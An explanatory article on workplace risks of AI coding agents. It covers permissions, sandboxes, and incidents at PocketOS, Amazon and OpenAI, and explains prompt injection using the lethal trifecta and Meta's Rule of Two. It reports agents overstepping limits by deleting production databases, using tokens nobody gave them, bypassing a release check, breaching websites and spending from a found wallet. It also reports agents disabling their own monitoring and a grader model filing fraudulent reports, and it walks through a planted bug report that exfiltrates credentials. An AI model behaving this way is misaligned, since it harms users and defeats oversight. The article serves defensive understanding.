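# AI Coding Agents at Work: Unauthorised Use, Use Without a Sandbox, and When to Refuse Access

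## What access does a coding agent get at work?

A coding agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and use online services to complete a task. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the agent in the code editor Cursor. Programmers use them to fix bugs, write tests and add features, but the agents can also do work other than coding. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* recommends the product for anything a person can do from the command line, the window for typing instructions to a computer, including writing documents and researching topics. An analyst or an office manager may well be using one too.

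A coding agent on a work laptop normally has the same permissions as the employee who started it, which may include access to customer records, live servers and company email. Some employers approve the use of agents, some refuse it, and some employees use them without asking. Unauthorised use means using an AI tool for work without the employer's approval, or using an approved tool in a way the employer's rules forbid. Surveys often call this "shadow AI". Whether an employer should allow, limit or refuse an agent depends first on what the agent can access.

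### How the agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message to the user. By then the agent may have made hundreds of tool calls, and its main product is usually the changed files on the machine rather than the message.

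In an example from Anthropic, a user types "fix the failing tests" (tests are small programs that check whether the code still does what it should). The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The user doesn't name any files or commands, so the model chooses each step based on the result of the previous one.

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes a small teaching agent called Ark, whose whole loop takes 18 lines of code. Ark works on a temporary copy of the project and has five tools: it can list files, read them, search them, run one fixed test command and finish by proposing a change. Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode each offer the model 18 tools or more. One of Codex's is a general tool for running commands, which alone lets an agent do most of what any program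 on the computer can do. Whoever builds and configures the harness therefore decides how much access an agent has, and two products that use the same model can differ widely in the access they give it.

Unlike a coding agent, a chatbot receives only the text an employee chooses to paste in, and nothing happens afterwards until the employee copies the answer somewhere. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its glossary between a chat assistant, which returns text that the user has to apply, and an agent, which reads, runs and changes things while the user watches or walks away.

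A coding agent can edit files on a laptop while sending its requests to a model hosted elsewhere, according to Microsoft's *Build with AI in VS Code*, a guide to the company's code editor. Whatever the agent reads becomes part of those requests. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, lists credentials, personal data and internal business logic among the things that can reach the provider this way. Even a careful employee could accidentally expose a customer list by starting an agent in a folder that contains one.

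### Why it inherits its user's reach

A coding agent, like any program an employee starts, runs with the permissions of that employee's account. The operating system ordinarily cannot distinguish a command the employee typed from one a model proposed. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agents' source code, states that every component of such an agent runs with the same privileges as the whole, so no internal boundary contains a fault in one component. Anthropic says of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

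The inheritance carries on downwards. A credential is a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it act on a system. Developers often keep credentials in environment variables, named values which the operating system hands to each program started in a session. Any command that an agent runs in such a session receives them automatically, as *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) explains, whether or not the command needs them. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) traces the same credentials further, into every helper agent that the first agent starts and every MCP server it uses. (An MCP server is a program that connects an agent to an outside service such as a chat system or a database; the letters stand for Model Context Protocol, the common standard for such connections.)

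All this conflicts with least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. An employee's account has permissions for a whole job, including the rare days when something breaks, but an agent repairing one web form needs only a small part of them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes deriving an agent's permissions from its task, so that an agent told to fix a failing test could not also alter the pipeline, the automated system that builds and releases the software. Instead of holding lasting passwords, the agent would get a short-lived credential from a separate service for each operation. This is more a future design than a description of how the average laptop is set up now.

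### One developer's laptop

Ines, an invented developer at an insurance company, opens a terminal in the folder of the company's claims website and asks an agent to fix a form. In this example, only her own account's permissions limit what the agent's commands can reach. The following describes what her computer would permit, which is much more than a well-behaved agent would do.

The agent can read all the source code in Ines's project and edit or delete any file there, including build scripts that later run without anyone looking at them. It can use the login saved by her version-control program to send changes to the shared repository her colleagues work from. Some agents confine their own file tools to the project. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* describes such a limit, but also notes that agents running locally don't run in a container and have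 direct access to system resources. A command the agent runs can therefore open anything Ines can open, such as last month's claims spreadsheet in her downloads folder, and post it to a website.

Saved credentials matter more than almost anything else on the disk. Ines has a settings file with a database password, a key that logs her in to company servers, and a token for the service from which her team downloads software components. The agent can read all three as text and use them to act on other machines in her name. If one of these is sent outside the company, in a command or in a request to the model's provider, anyone who obtains it may be able to use it until somebody cancels it.

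Ines's browser is signed in to the expenses system, the staff directory and an administrator's console. Websites keep a user signed in by storing a token in the browser's files. A program running under her account may be able to copy it, although browsers encrypt these tokens and some operating systems protect them well. If she has given the agent control of the browser or the screen, it has more direct access. It sees the pages she would see, and can change settings, submit forms and upload files on them. Anthropic notes that when Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's actual desktop, with a separate permission prompt for each application.

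Ines manages the company's rented servers with a command-line tool that is already signed in, so the agent could use it to read customer databases, backups and logs, copy them to an outside account, or shut down and delete the machines that hold them. Some of these machines are test copies and others are production systems, which customers or staff depend on, and often a single word in a command determines which is affected. Mistakes on these servers are also the hardest to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but Anthropic says that this cannot cover actions on remote databases, online services or deployments. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that pressing stop does not undo completed commands, network requests or deployments.

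The agent may not have access to chat and mail until Ines connects them, which takes a few minutes with an MCP server. It can then read her colleagues' messages and attachments and, if the connection permits writing, delete messages or send new ones to customers under her name. Access to mail can also let the agent into other accounts, because many services send password-reset links by email. According to OWASP, a coding agent needs no access to email, payment or administrative tools.

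Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. It can appear in material the agent reads, such as a web page, a bug report or an email. For Ines, this means that people without an account at her company might use hers through the agent.

### Permission to act, and the limits of reach

Two kinds of control limit this access. An approval prompt asks the user to allow or deny an action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Recent versions instead start in a mode where a second AI model reviews actions and allows or blocks them in the user's place. Bypass mode removes almost all prompts and reviews, though a few drastic actions, such as deleting the user's home directory, still trigger a prompt by default.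 Anthropic tells users to use bypass mode only in isolated environments.

Approval prompts tend to cover changes more than reading. Cursor's *Agent Security* states that reading files and searching code need no approval by default, although files can be put off limits in advance. A company worried mainly about disclosure may therefore see no prompt when an agent reads a confidential file.

A sandbox is a technical barrier, enforced by the operating system or a separate machine, that limits which files, networks and privileges an agent can reach. It works whether or not anyone is paying attention. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* distinguishes permission modes, which determine whether an action runs, from isolation, which determines what the action can touch once it does. OpenAI's *Sandbox* and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* make the same distinction. A sandbox may cover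 only part of an agent. Codex's sandbox, for example, does not cover tools from MCP servers, which, according to Bolin, have to enforce their own limits.

### Approved is not the same as sandboxed

Whether an employer has approved the use of a coding agent and whether the agent runs in a sandbox are independent questions, though discussions of "safe" and "unsafe" use at work often confuse them. All four combinations occur in ordinary circumstances.

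| | With a sandbox | Without a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the employer | The company supplies Codex with settings that employees cannot change and that keep it inside a sandbox. | The company buys Claude Code licences. Ines installs it and never switches the sandbox on. |
| Not approved | A tester pays for Codex herself and uses it on company code, with its default sandbox in place. | An analyst installs a free agent on his work laptop and sets it to bypass mode to be rid of the prompts. |

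OpenAI runs its own agent, Codex, in the first way. Under the staff rules in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex may run only in sandboxed modes and must get approval before contacting an unfamiliar internet address.

Ines's case, in which an approved agent runs without a sandbox, can happen without anyone being careless. According to Anthropic's documentation as of May 2026, the user turned on Claude Code's sandbox with a command. If a required component was missing, the program by default showed a warning and ran commands without the sandbox. Codex, by contrast, applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. If an employer approves "coding agents" in general, its exposure therefore depends on which product an employee picks and which settings the employee leaves unchanged.

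The tester's sandbox protects her laptop, but it doesn't change what the agent sends to the model, so the company's code still goes to a provider with which her employer may have no contract. Approval also depends on how the product is used. If the insurer's rules forbid bypass mode and Ines turns it on, her use becomes unauthorised even though the licence is valid.

### Refusal comes in degrees

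A company's refusal to grant access can be partial or temporary. To block an agent entirely, the company can use software allowlisting, which lets only listed programs run on its laptops. It can also refuse access by role, for example by allowing an agent for developers of an internal website but not for staff with access to payroll.

An employer can allow a coding agent but block its access to certain files. University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* describes how administrators can do this through managed settings, which employees cannot change. If a managed rule denies the agent's own file tools access to a path, users cannot override it. The sandbox has a separate list of forbidden paths for commands, and users can add exceptions to that list, so administrators who want to block a folder need to know which list is blocking it.

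An employer can refuse an agent access to a system or forbid it to take a particular action. OWASP, for example, advises that agents in a development environment should have no access to production credentials or deployment keys. Ines's employer might let the agent edit code but forbid it to send changes to the shared repository. In Claude Code, a rule denying such an action applies in every mode, including bypass mode, which administrators can also disable.

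Finally, a refusal can be temporary. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends introducing agents in phases, expanding their access as operators come to understand them and reducing it after failures. It also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would let Ines's agent repair the web form but keep it away from nearly everything else on her machine.

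## What has gone wrong when agents had broad access?

Agents with broad access have deleted live data, used credentials that nobody gave them and broken into other organisations' websites. The best-documented cases come from Amazon, OpenAI and a small software company called PocketOS. Most of the published facts come from people with a stake in who gets blamed, so the source of each claim matters.

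### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

- **Overeager behaviour.** The agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but goes further than the user would allow. It might use a credential it happened to find, or delete something that seemed to be in the way.
- **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges how much an action will affect, for example because it takes a shared system for a test copy.
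- **Prompt injection.** An attacker's planted text diverts the agent from the user's task.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote, before the incidents of summer 2026 came to light, that it did not currently see this in practice.

Anthropic also keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared repository. Another agent uploaded an engineer's login token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run migrations (changes to how a database is organised) on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness.

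Other examples adapted from the log began with ordinary work. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs running on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Another agent hit a login error and began searching settings files and environment variables for other tokens it could use. Another prepared to post a script on an outside website to share it for debugging. When a safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

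The causes overlap. The agent that picked the wrong job was mistaken about which job the user meant, and it also acted on a guess when it could have asked. To tell overeagerness from an honest mistake, a company investigating an incident needs to know what the agent believed at the time, but it usually has only the commands and whatever the model wrote while working.

### PocketOS loses its database

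PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026 a Cursor agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database. The founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, blaming Cursor and the cloud provider Railway more than the model.

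According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it ran into credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a disk rented from Railway. To do that it needed a token, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. He says he did not know that it also worked for every other command Railway accepts from programs, including deleting volumes.

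The agent sent a single deletion command. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held production data, without asking for confirmation. Railway stored a volume's backups on that same volume, so they were deleted too. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup he could still use was three months old.

On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

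Crane wrote in his post that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored the old backup, and his customers were working again with large gaps in their records. His post therefore doesn't quite support the 30-hour outage reported in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. On 27 April, in a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Crane wrote that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Three months of records were thus missing for about three days.

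Railway has confirmed the core of this. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that the deletion ran immediately. The staging task, the mismatched credentials, the unrelated file and the token's original purpose are details from Crane. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

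Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens did exist, including one for a single project that a customer could restrict to one environment, but admits that Railway's design made it easy to create a token with more access than the work needed. Both may be partly right, since Abdelwahab lists a token that can be limited to one environment but no ordinary token limited to one kind of operation, such as managing web addresses. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

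Crane's post became famous for the agent's "confession". When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This reply is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model asked to explain an action writes a plausible explanation afterwards, which may not match what produced the action. The commands the agent ran are better evidence. Nobody had asked it to delete anything or to use that token, so the case counts as overeager behaviour whatever the agent took the volume to be. If the explanation is accurate, the agent also made an honest mistake about what the deletion would affect, which made the case much worse.

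Crane also says that Cursor's standing instructions and his own project rules both warned the agent against destructive actions. He concludes that such instructions are only advice to the model, and that only the systems receiving its commands can enforce a limit. Deletions made through Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours and could be undone, and Railway has since extended this to every deletion, including those sent by programs.

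### Amazon and the Kiro outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells to customers and uses itself. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. Amazon denies that AI was the cause.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a newspaper report based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December, engineers allowed Kiro to make changes to a system that customers use. The agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer running them and gave them the same permissions. AWS would normally require a second person to approve such changes, but the engineers did not need that approval in this case.

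Amazon replied with a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, which attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* gives the company's position as "user error, not AI error". Amazon said the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and that no customer had asked about it. It also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts.

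Amazon and the Financial Times disagree less than the headlines suggest. Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration, and its statement does not address the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The newspaper also reported the broad permissions that Amazon blames. They disagree about a second incident, which the newspaper linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing where it took place.

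Amazon says it added numerous safeguards after the December event and names one, mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder also mentions staff training, and says such measures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem was simply user error. That inference is weak, since a second engineer could stop a bad deletion whether a colleague or an agent had proposed it. The Stack makes the more useful point that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

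It isn't clear which of Anthropic's causes fits. Rebuilding an environment from scratch is often a sensible way to repair a test system. Kiro may have misidentified the system it was working on, or it may have identified it correctly and gone beyond what the engineers wanted. Nobody has published the engineers' instructions to Kiro.

A second dispute followed in March 2026, over Amazon's shopping site. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried a Financial Times report on a briefing note for an engineers' meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It no longer referred to AI by the time of the meeting, according to CNBC reporting cited by Fortune (2026). Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate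 advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI.

### The incidents OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI began publishing reports of its agents' misbehaviour after some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in became public in July 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had described 19 cases by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

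These cases differ from the ones at PocketOS and Amazon because many happened while OpenAI was training or testing its own models. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes six that involved unreleased models, including some that hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online. Employers can learn from these cases how far a capable agent may go when it has internet access and a hard task, but they can learn much less about an approved product fixing a web form.

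In a case that OpenAI rated critical, a government website refused a model's request, and the model got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. It questioned several times in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but carried on. A second model, which graded the work, did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. Grades shape what a model learns to do, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that cheating which a scoring program fails to notice still earns a reward and so becomes more likely.

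In another test, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the wallet to make a payment. It too had questioned whether it had permission, but it reasoned that anyone could take the money because the wallet's details were public, and that the funds were "effectively abandoned". This happened on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September. In the second case that OpenAI rated critical, a model that was looking up public data gained access to internal systems and changed them.

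The incident with the largest political effect took place in Australia. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website with data on the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In November his government announced plans for an AI regulator that could penalise companies for not reporting cybersecurity incidents quickly.

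Some OpenAI agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Forlini classes all 19 cases as "misalignment", meaning that a model fails to follow instructions or does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. Anthropic's fourth cause is narrower because it requires the agent to have a goal of its own. By that standard, the hospital and wallet cases look more like overeager behaviour, because the models were still trying to finish their assigned tasks. But these cases are more troubling than PocketOS because the models had raised the question of permission in writing and went ahead anyway.

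The latest of the 19 cases, from 6 October, is harder to explain as excessive helpfulness. An AI model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation.

### Would narrower permissions have prevented the harm?

People who dispute whether a case was an "AI error" or an "access-control error" are partly arguing about reputation. It is more useful for an employer to ask whether an agent with only the permissions its task needed could still have caused the harm, however the model behaved.

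The agent at PocketOS almost certainly could not have deleted the volume with no token, or with one that worked only for managing web addresses. Restricting the token to staging would probably have prevented the deletion too, unless staging and production shared the volume, a possibility raised in the agent's own explanation. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, faults the setup for letting an agent work with production-level access. Crane would reply that he never knowingly granted such access. Both points support checking what a credential can do before leaving it where an agent can read it.

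Kiro's outage was preventable in the same way. Amazon defended Kiro by saying that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. If so, a correctly configured role would presumably have stopped the deletion, no matter who or what proposed it. Amazon's explanation is therefore a good argument for limiting agents' permissions.

The agent may still have mattered, because the outage required both a role that permitted the deletion and a decision to delete. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made the same decision, but that doesn't show how often a person would have. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is a weaker claim than having evidence that they are equally rare.

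In the OpenAI cases, nobody had given the agent permission to open Medicare's non-public files or spend the money in the wallet, and the access that mattered was its internet connection. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes reports in which both companies attributed much of what happened to small operational mistakes that left online access open, and to tasks so difficult that the agents cheated. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. An agent with no route to the Medicare portal could not have broken into it, so narrower access would have worked here too. But the model's conduct matters more than in Kiro's case, because this agent got around a barrier, while Kiro used a permission it had.

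The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on news reports of a milder case, in which an AI assistant used a gym's booking system. The assistant booked classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The user had not asked for either action. The missing limit was in the gym's system, which the user could not fix.

Some cases in Anthropic's log show the limits of narrower permissions. An agent told to clean up old branches has to be able to delete branches. Its user could restrict it to branches on the laptop, but if the job is to tidy the shared repository, the agent needs a permission that would also let it delete the wrong branches there. Likewise, an administrator could let an agent cancel only its user's own jobs, but it might still cancel the wrong one. In such cases a company has to rely on someone checking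 the action, on an automatic reviewer, which will miss some mistakes, or on being able to reverse the damage. Railway's 48-hour delay makes such a reversal possible, and it would have saved PocketOS's data even though the token had too many permissions.

No limit on the tool would have prevented the Amazon incident involving an outdated wiki, because the tool gave bad advice and an engineer with legitimate access acted on it.

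### What a collection of incidents cannot show

These cases are all failures, and nobody knows how many sessions ran without one in the same months. Without that number, we can't estimate the risk of a session, say whether Cursor or Kiro is riskier, or tell whether agents delete production data more often than engineers do. Nineteen reports from OpenAI could reflect reckless deployment or an unusually thorough search for incidents. A rise in reported incidents could result from increased use alone.

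The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. A database deleted in nine seconds is more likely to attract attention than a wrongly deleted branch that is quickly restored. Companies also choose what to reveal. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI left out an incident in which its agents took over a German-language coding forum, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits, because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents had also sent tens of thousands of requests to a single page at Vanderbilt University and, in the process, written a user's access key into a publicly visible log. An employer whose staff lost data through an unauthorised agent would have even less reason to disclose it.

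*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, relies mostly on public reporting. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. There could be far more failures than the published number, and the risk of any single session could still be small.

Only partial figures are available. Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions by agents in its employees' sessions to test its automatic reviewer. Either the employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because Anthropic chose them for being dangerous.

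Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems, a rough rate of one per 47,000 transcripts. Because these were security tests, the rate can't be applied to office work. It may also be too low, because Anthropic used an AI agent for the search. The search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and when Anthropic reviewed them in August, it found a fourth incident, from January.

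## Can an agent be turned against its user by what it reads?

Unlike the failures described so far, prompt injection needs an attacker. Newer models follow planted instructions much less often than older ones, but researchers keep finding attacks that work.

### How planted text becomes an order

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. In a coding agent, the sequence contains the maker's standing instructions, the user's request, every file the agent has opened and the output of every command it has run. The harness labels these parts, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a file's. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it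 may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025) that a model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that following instructions in text is also what makes models useful. An agent told to fix a bug has to act on the bug report, and an agent installing software may have to follow a guide written by a stranger. Because the agent can't do its job if it ignores all such instructions, it has to judge which ones serve the user, and an attacker tries to make a harmful one look like the rest.

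Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into producing something its maker forbids. In the attacks discussed here, the user is the victim and may have typed nothing unusual. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls these attacks agent hijacking.

### A bug report that asks for a file

Suppose Ines's insurer lets customers report faults on its claims website, and the reports go straight into her team's task list. A stranger reports a form that really is broken and adds a paragraph asking whoever repairs it to send a settings file to an outside address. Ines would find that request odd, but an agent might treat it as part of the repair.

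| What happens | What could break the chain |
|---|---|
| 1. The stranger files the report. | The agent may read only reports written by staff, or someone checks outside reports first. |
| 2. Ines asks the agent to fix the fault, and the harness adds the report to the conversation. | A scanner flags the planted paragraph. |
| 3. The model takes the paragraph as part of the task and asks to open the settings file. | The model recognises that the request does not come from Ines and ignores it. |
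| 4. The harness opens the file, which contains a database password. | The file is not on this machine, or the agent cannot read it. |
| 5. The model requests a command that sends the file out. | Ines or an automatic reviewer refuses the command, or a network limit blocks the address. |
| 6. The agent repairs the form and tells Ines that it has finished. | Someone reads the log of commands and cancels the password before the stranger uses it. |

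Keeping the report or file away from the agent, or blocking the address, works regardless of how the model interprets the text. The scanner, the model's own judgement and the reviewer all depend on recognising a trick that the attacker has designed to look ordinary.

Ines may never learn of the theft, because the form now works and the agent reports nothing else in its closing message. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that most products show a history of the agent's actions, but that the history is so long that it is very hard to check in practice.

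*IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Singh, Yang and Chen at Concordia University tested such attacks using 696 malicious variants of six bug reports from two open-source projects. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that text invisible to people, planted in Microsoft's service for managing software projects, could steer an agent into opening sensitive data with a developer's permissions.

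### The lethal trifecta

Willison's article of June 2025 offers a simple test for whether an attacker can steal data in this way. The danger arises when one agent combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

He calls the combination the lethal trifecta. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft. An agent with no private data has nothing worth stealing, and one that reads only trusted text never receives the attacker's instructions. An agent with no way to send data out might still open the password file, but the attacker would never get it.

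An ingredient has to be removed completely, which is difficult. Willison describes the ways data can leave as "almost limitless". An agent that can request a web page, load an image or show the user a link to click can put stolen data into the address. A single tool may also supply all three ingredients. GitHub's MCP server could read public bug reports written by anyone, open private repositories, and publish proposed code changes that exposed private data.

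When researchers report such a flaw, the vendor usually blocks the route by which data could leave, but the model remains just as likely to follow malicious instructions in what it reads. The repair helps customers who use the product as sold, but an employee who connects an agent to mail, a web browser and the company's code has built a combination that no vendor has checked.

An ordinary coding agent on a work laptop has all three parts of the trifecta from the start. It can read credentials and unpublished code, it reads components and documentation written by strangers, and it can usually reach the internet. The untrusted text is probably the hardest of the three for a programmer to remove, because most modern software includes other people's code. Moving credentials elsewhere and limiting network access interfere less with the work.

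### Meta's Rule of Two

Theft is only one thing an attacker might want. The stranger's paragraph could instead have asked the agent to delete a database or weaken a security check, and neither requires sending anything out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, extends Willison's idea to cover such actions. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it states, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

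- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers any action that alters something, such as editing a record or releasing software. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should work only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

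Meta gives the example of an internal coding agent that changes production systems with little human involvement. This agent has B and C, so the company has to remove A. It does this by filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it, and people review material the filter wrongly excludes. Ines's employer could do the same by letting her agent see only reports from colleagues. Or it could let the agent read customers' reports in a test environment without real data or credentials, which would remove B.

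An agent can also change from one pair to another during a session. Meta describes an agent that first searches the internet without access to internal systems, then gains that access and permanently loses the ability to communicate externally. Any planted text it picked up online is still in the conversation, but can no longer make the agent send data out.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because the trifecta had covered only data theft, but he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta then replaced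 "safe" with "lower risk".

Ayzenberg answers the objection, but an employer still has to identify every sensitive system an agent can reach. PocketOS's founder believed that his token could only manage web addresses, so he would have misclassified it.

mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post, raises a second ambiguity: whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. The answer matters because many agents save notes for later sessions. If planted text gets into those notes, starting a new session doesn't remove it, and an agent with only two properties today could carry the attack into a session with a different pair tomorrow.

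The rule also covers only prompt injection. Nobody has reported hostile text in the PocketOS case, so an agent limited to B and C could have deleted that database while complying with the rule. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege. Meta also warns that a user may approve a risky action without checking it, which weakens the supervision the rule requires when an agent has all three properties.

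### Is a complete fix possible?

The older flaw in David C's title is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website inserts whatever a visitor types into its query, so a visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which mark the visitor's text as data so that the database never runs it as a command.

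David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions over data, mark outside text as data or scan it for attacks, but each method imposes a distinction between instructions and data that the technology does not have. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

He prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into using its higher ones. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He advises limiting the system's actions through safeguards that don't rely on a model. One rule he recommends, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing.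 Ines's agent would then have only a customer's permissions while reading a customer's report. He writes that if the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, it may not be a good use for a language model.

Experience with earlier defences supports him. In the article that discusses Meta's rule, Willison also summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by fourteen researchers, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. They revised their attacks repeatedly in response to each defence, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

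The security writer Bruce Schneier is more optimistic. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), he agrees that prevention is impossible in the general case but says that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. One of his readers replied that nobody had proved prevention impossible and that a different model architecture might separate trusted from untrusted text. That is a fair point about future systems, but it doesn't help an employer choosing among today's.

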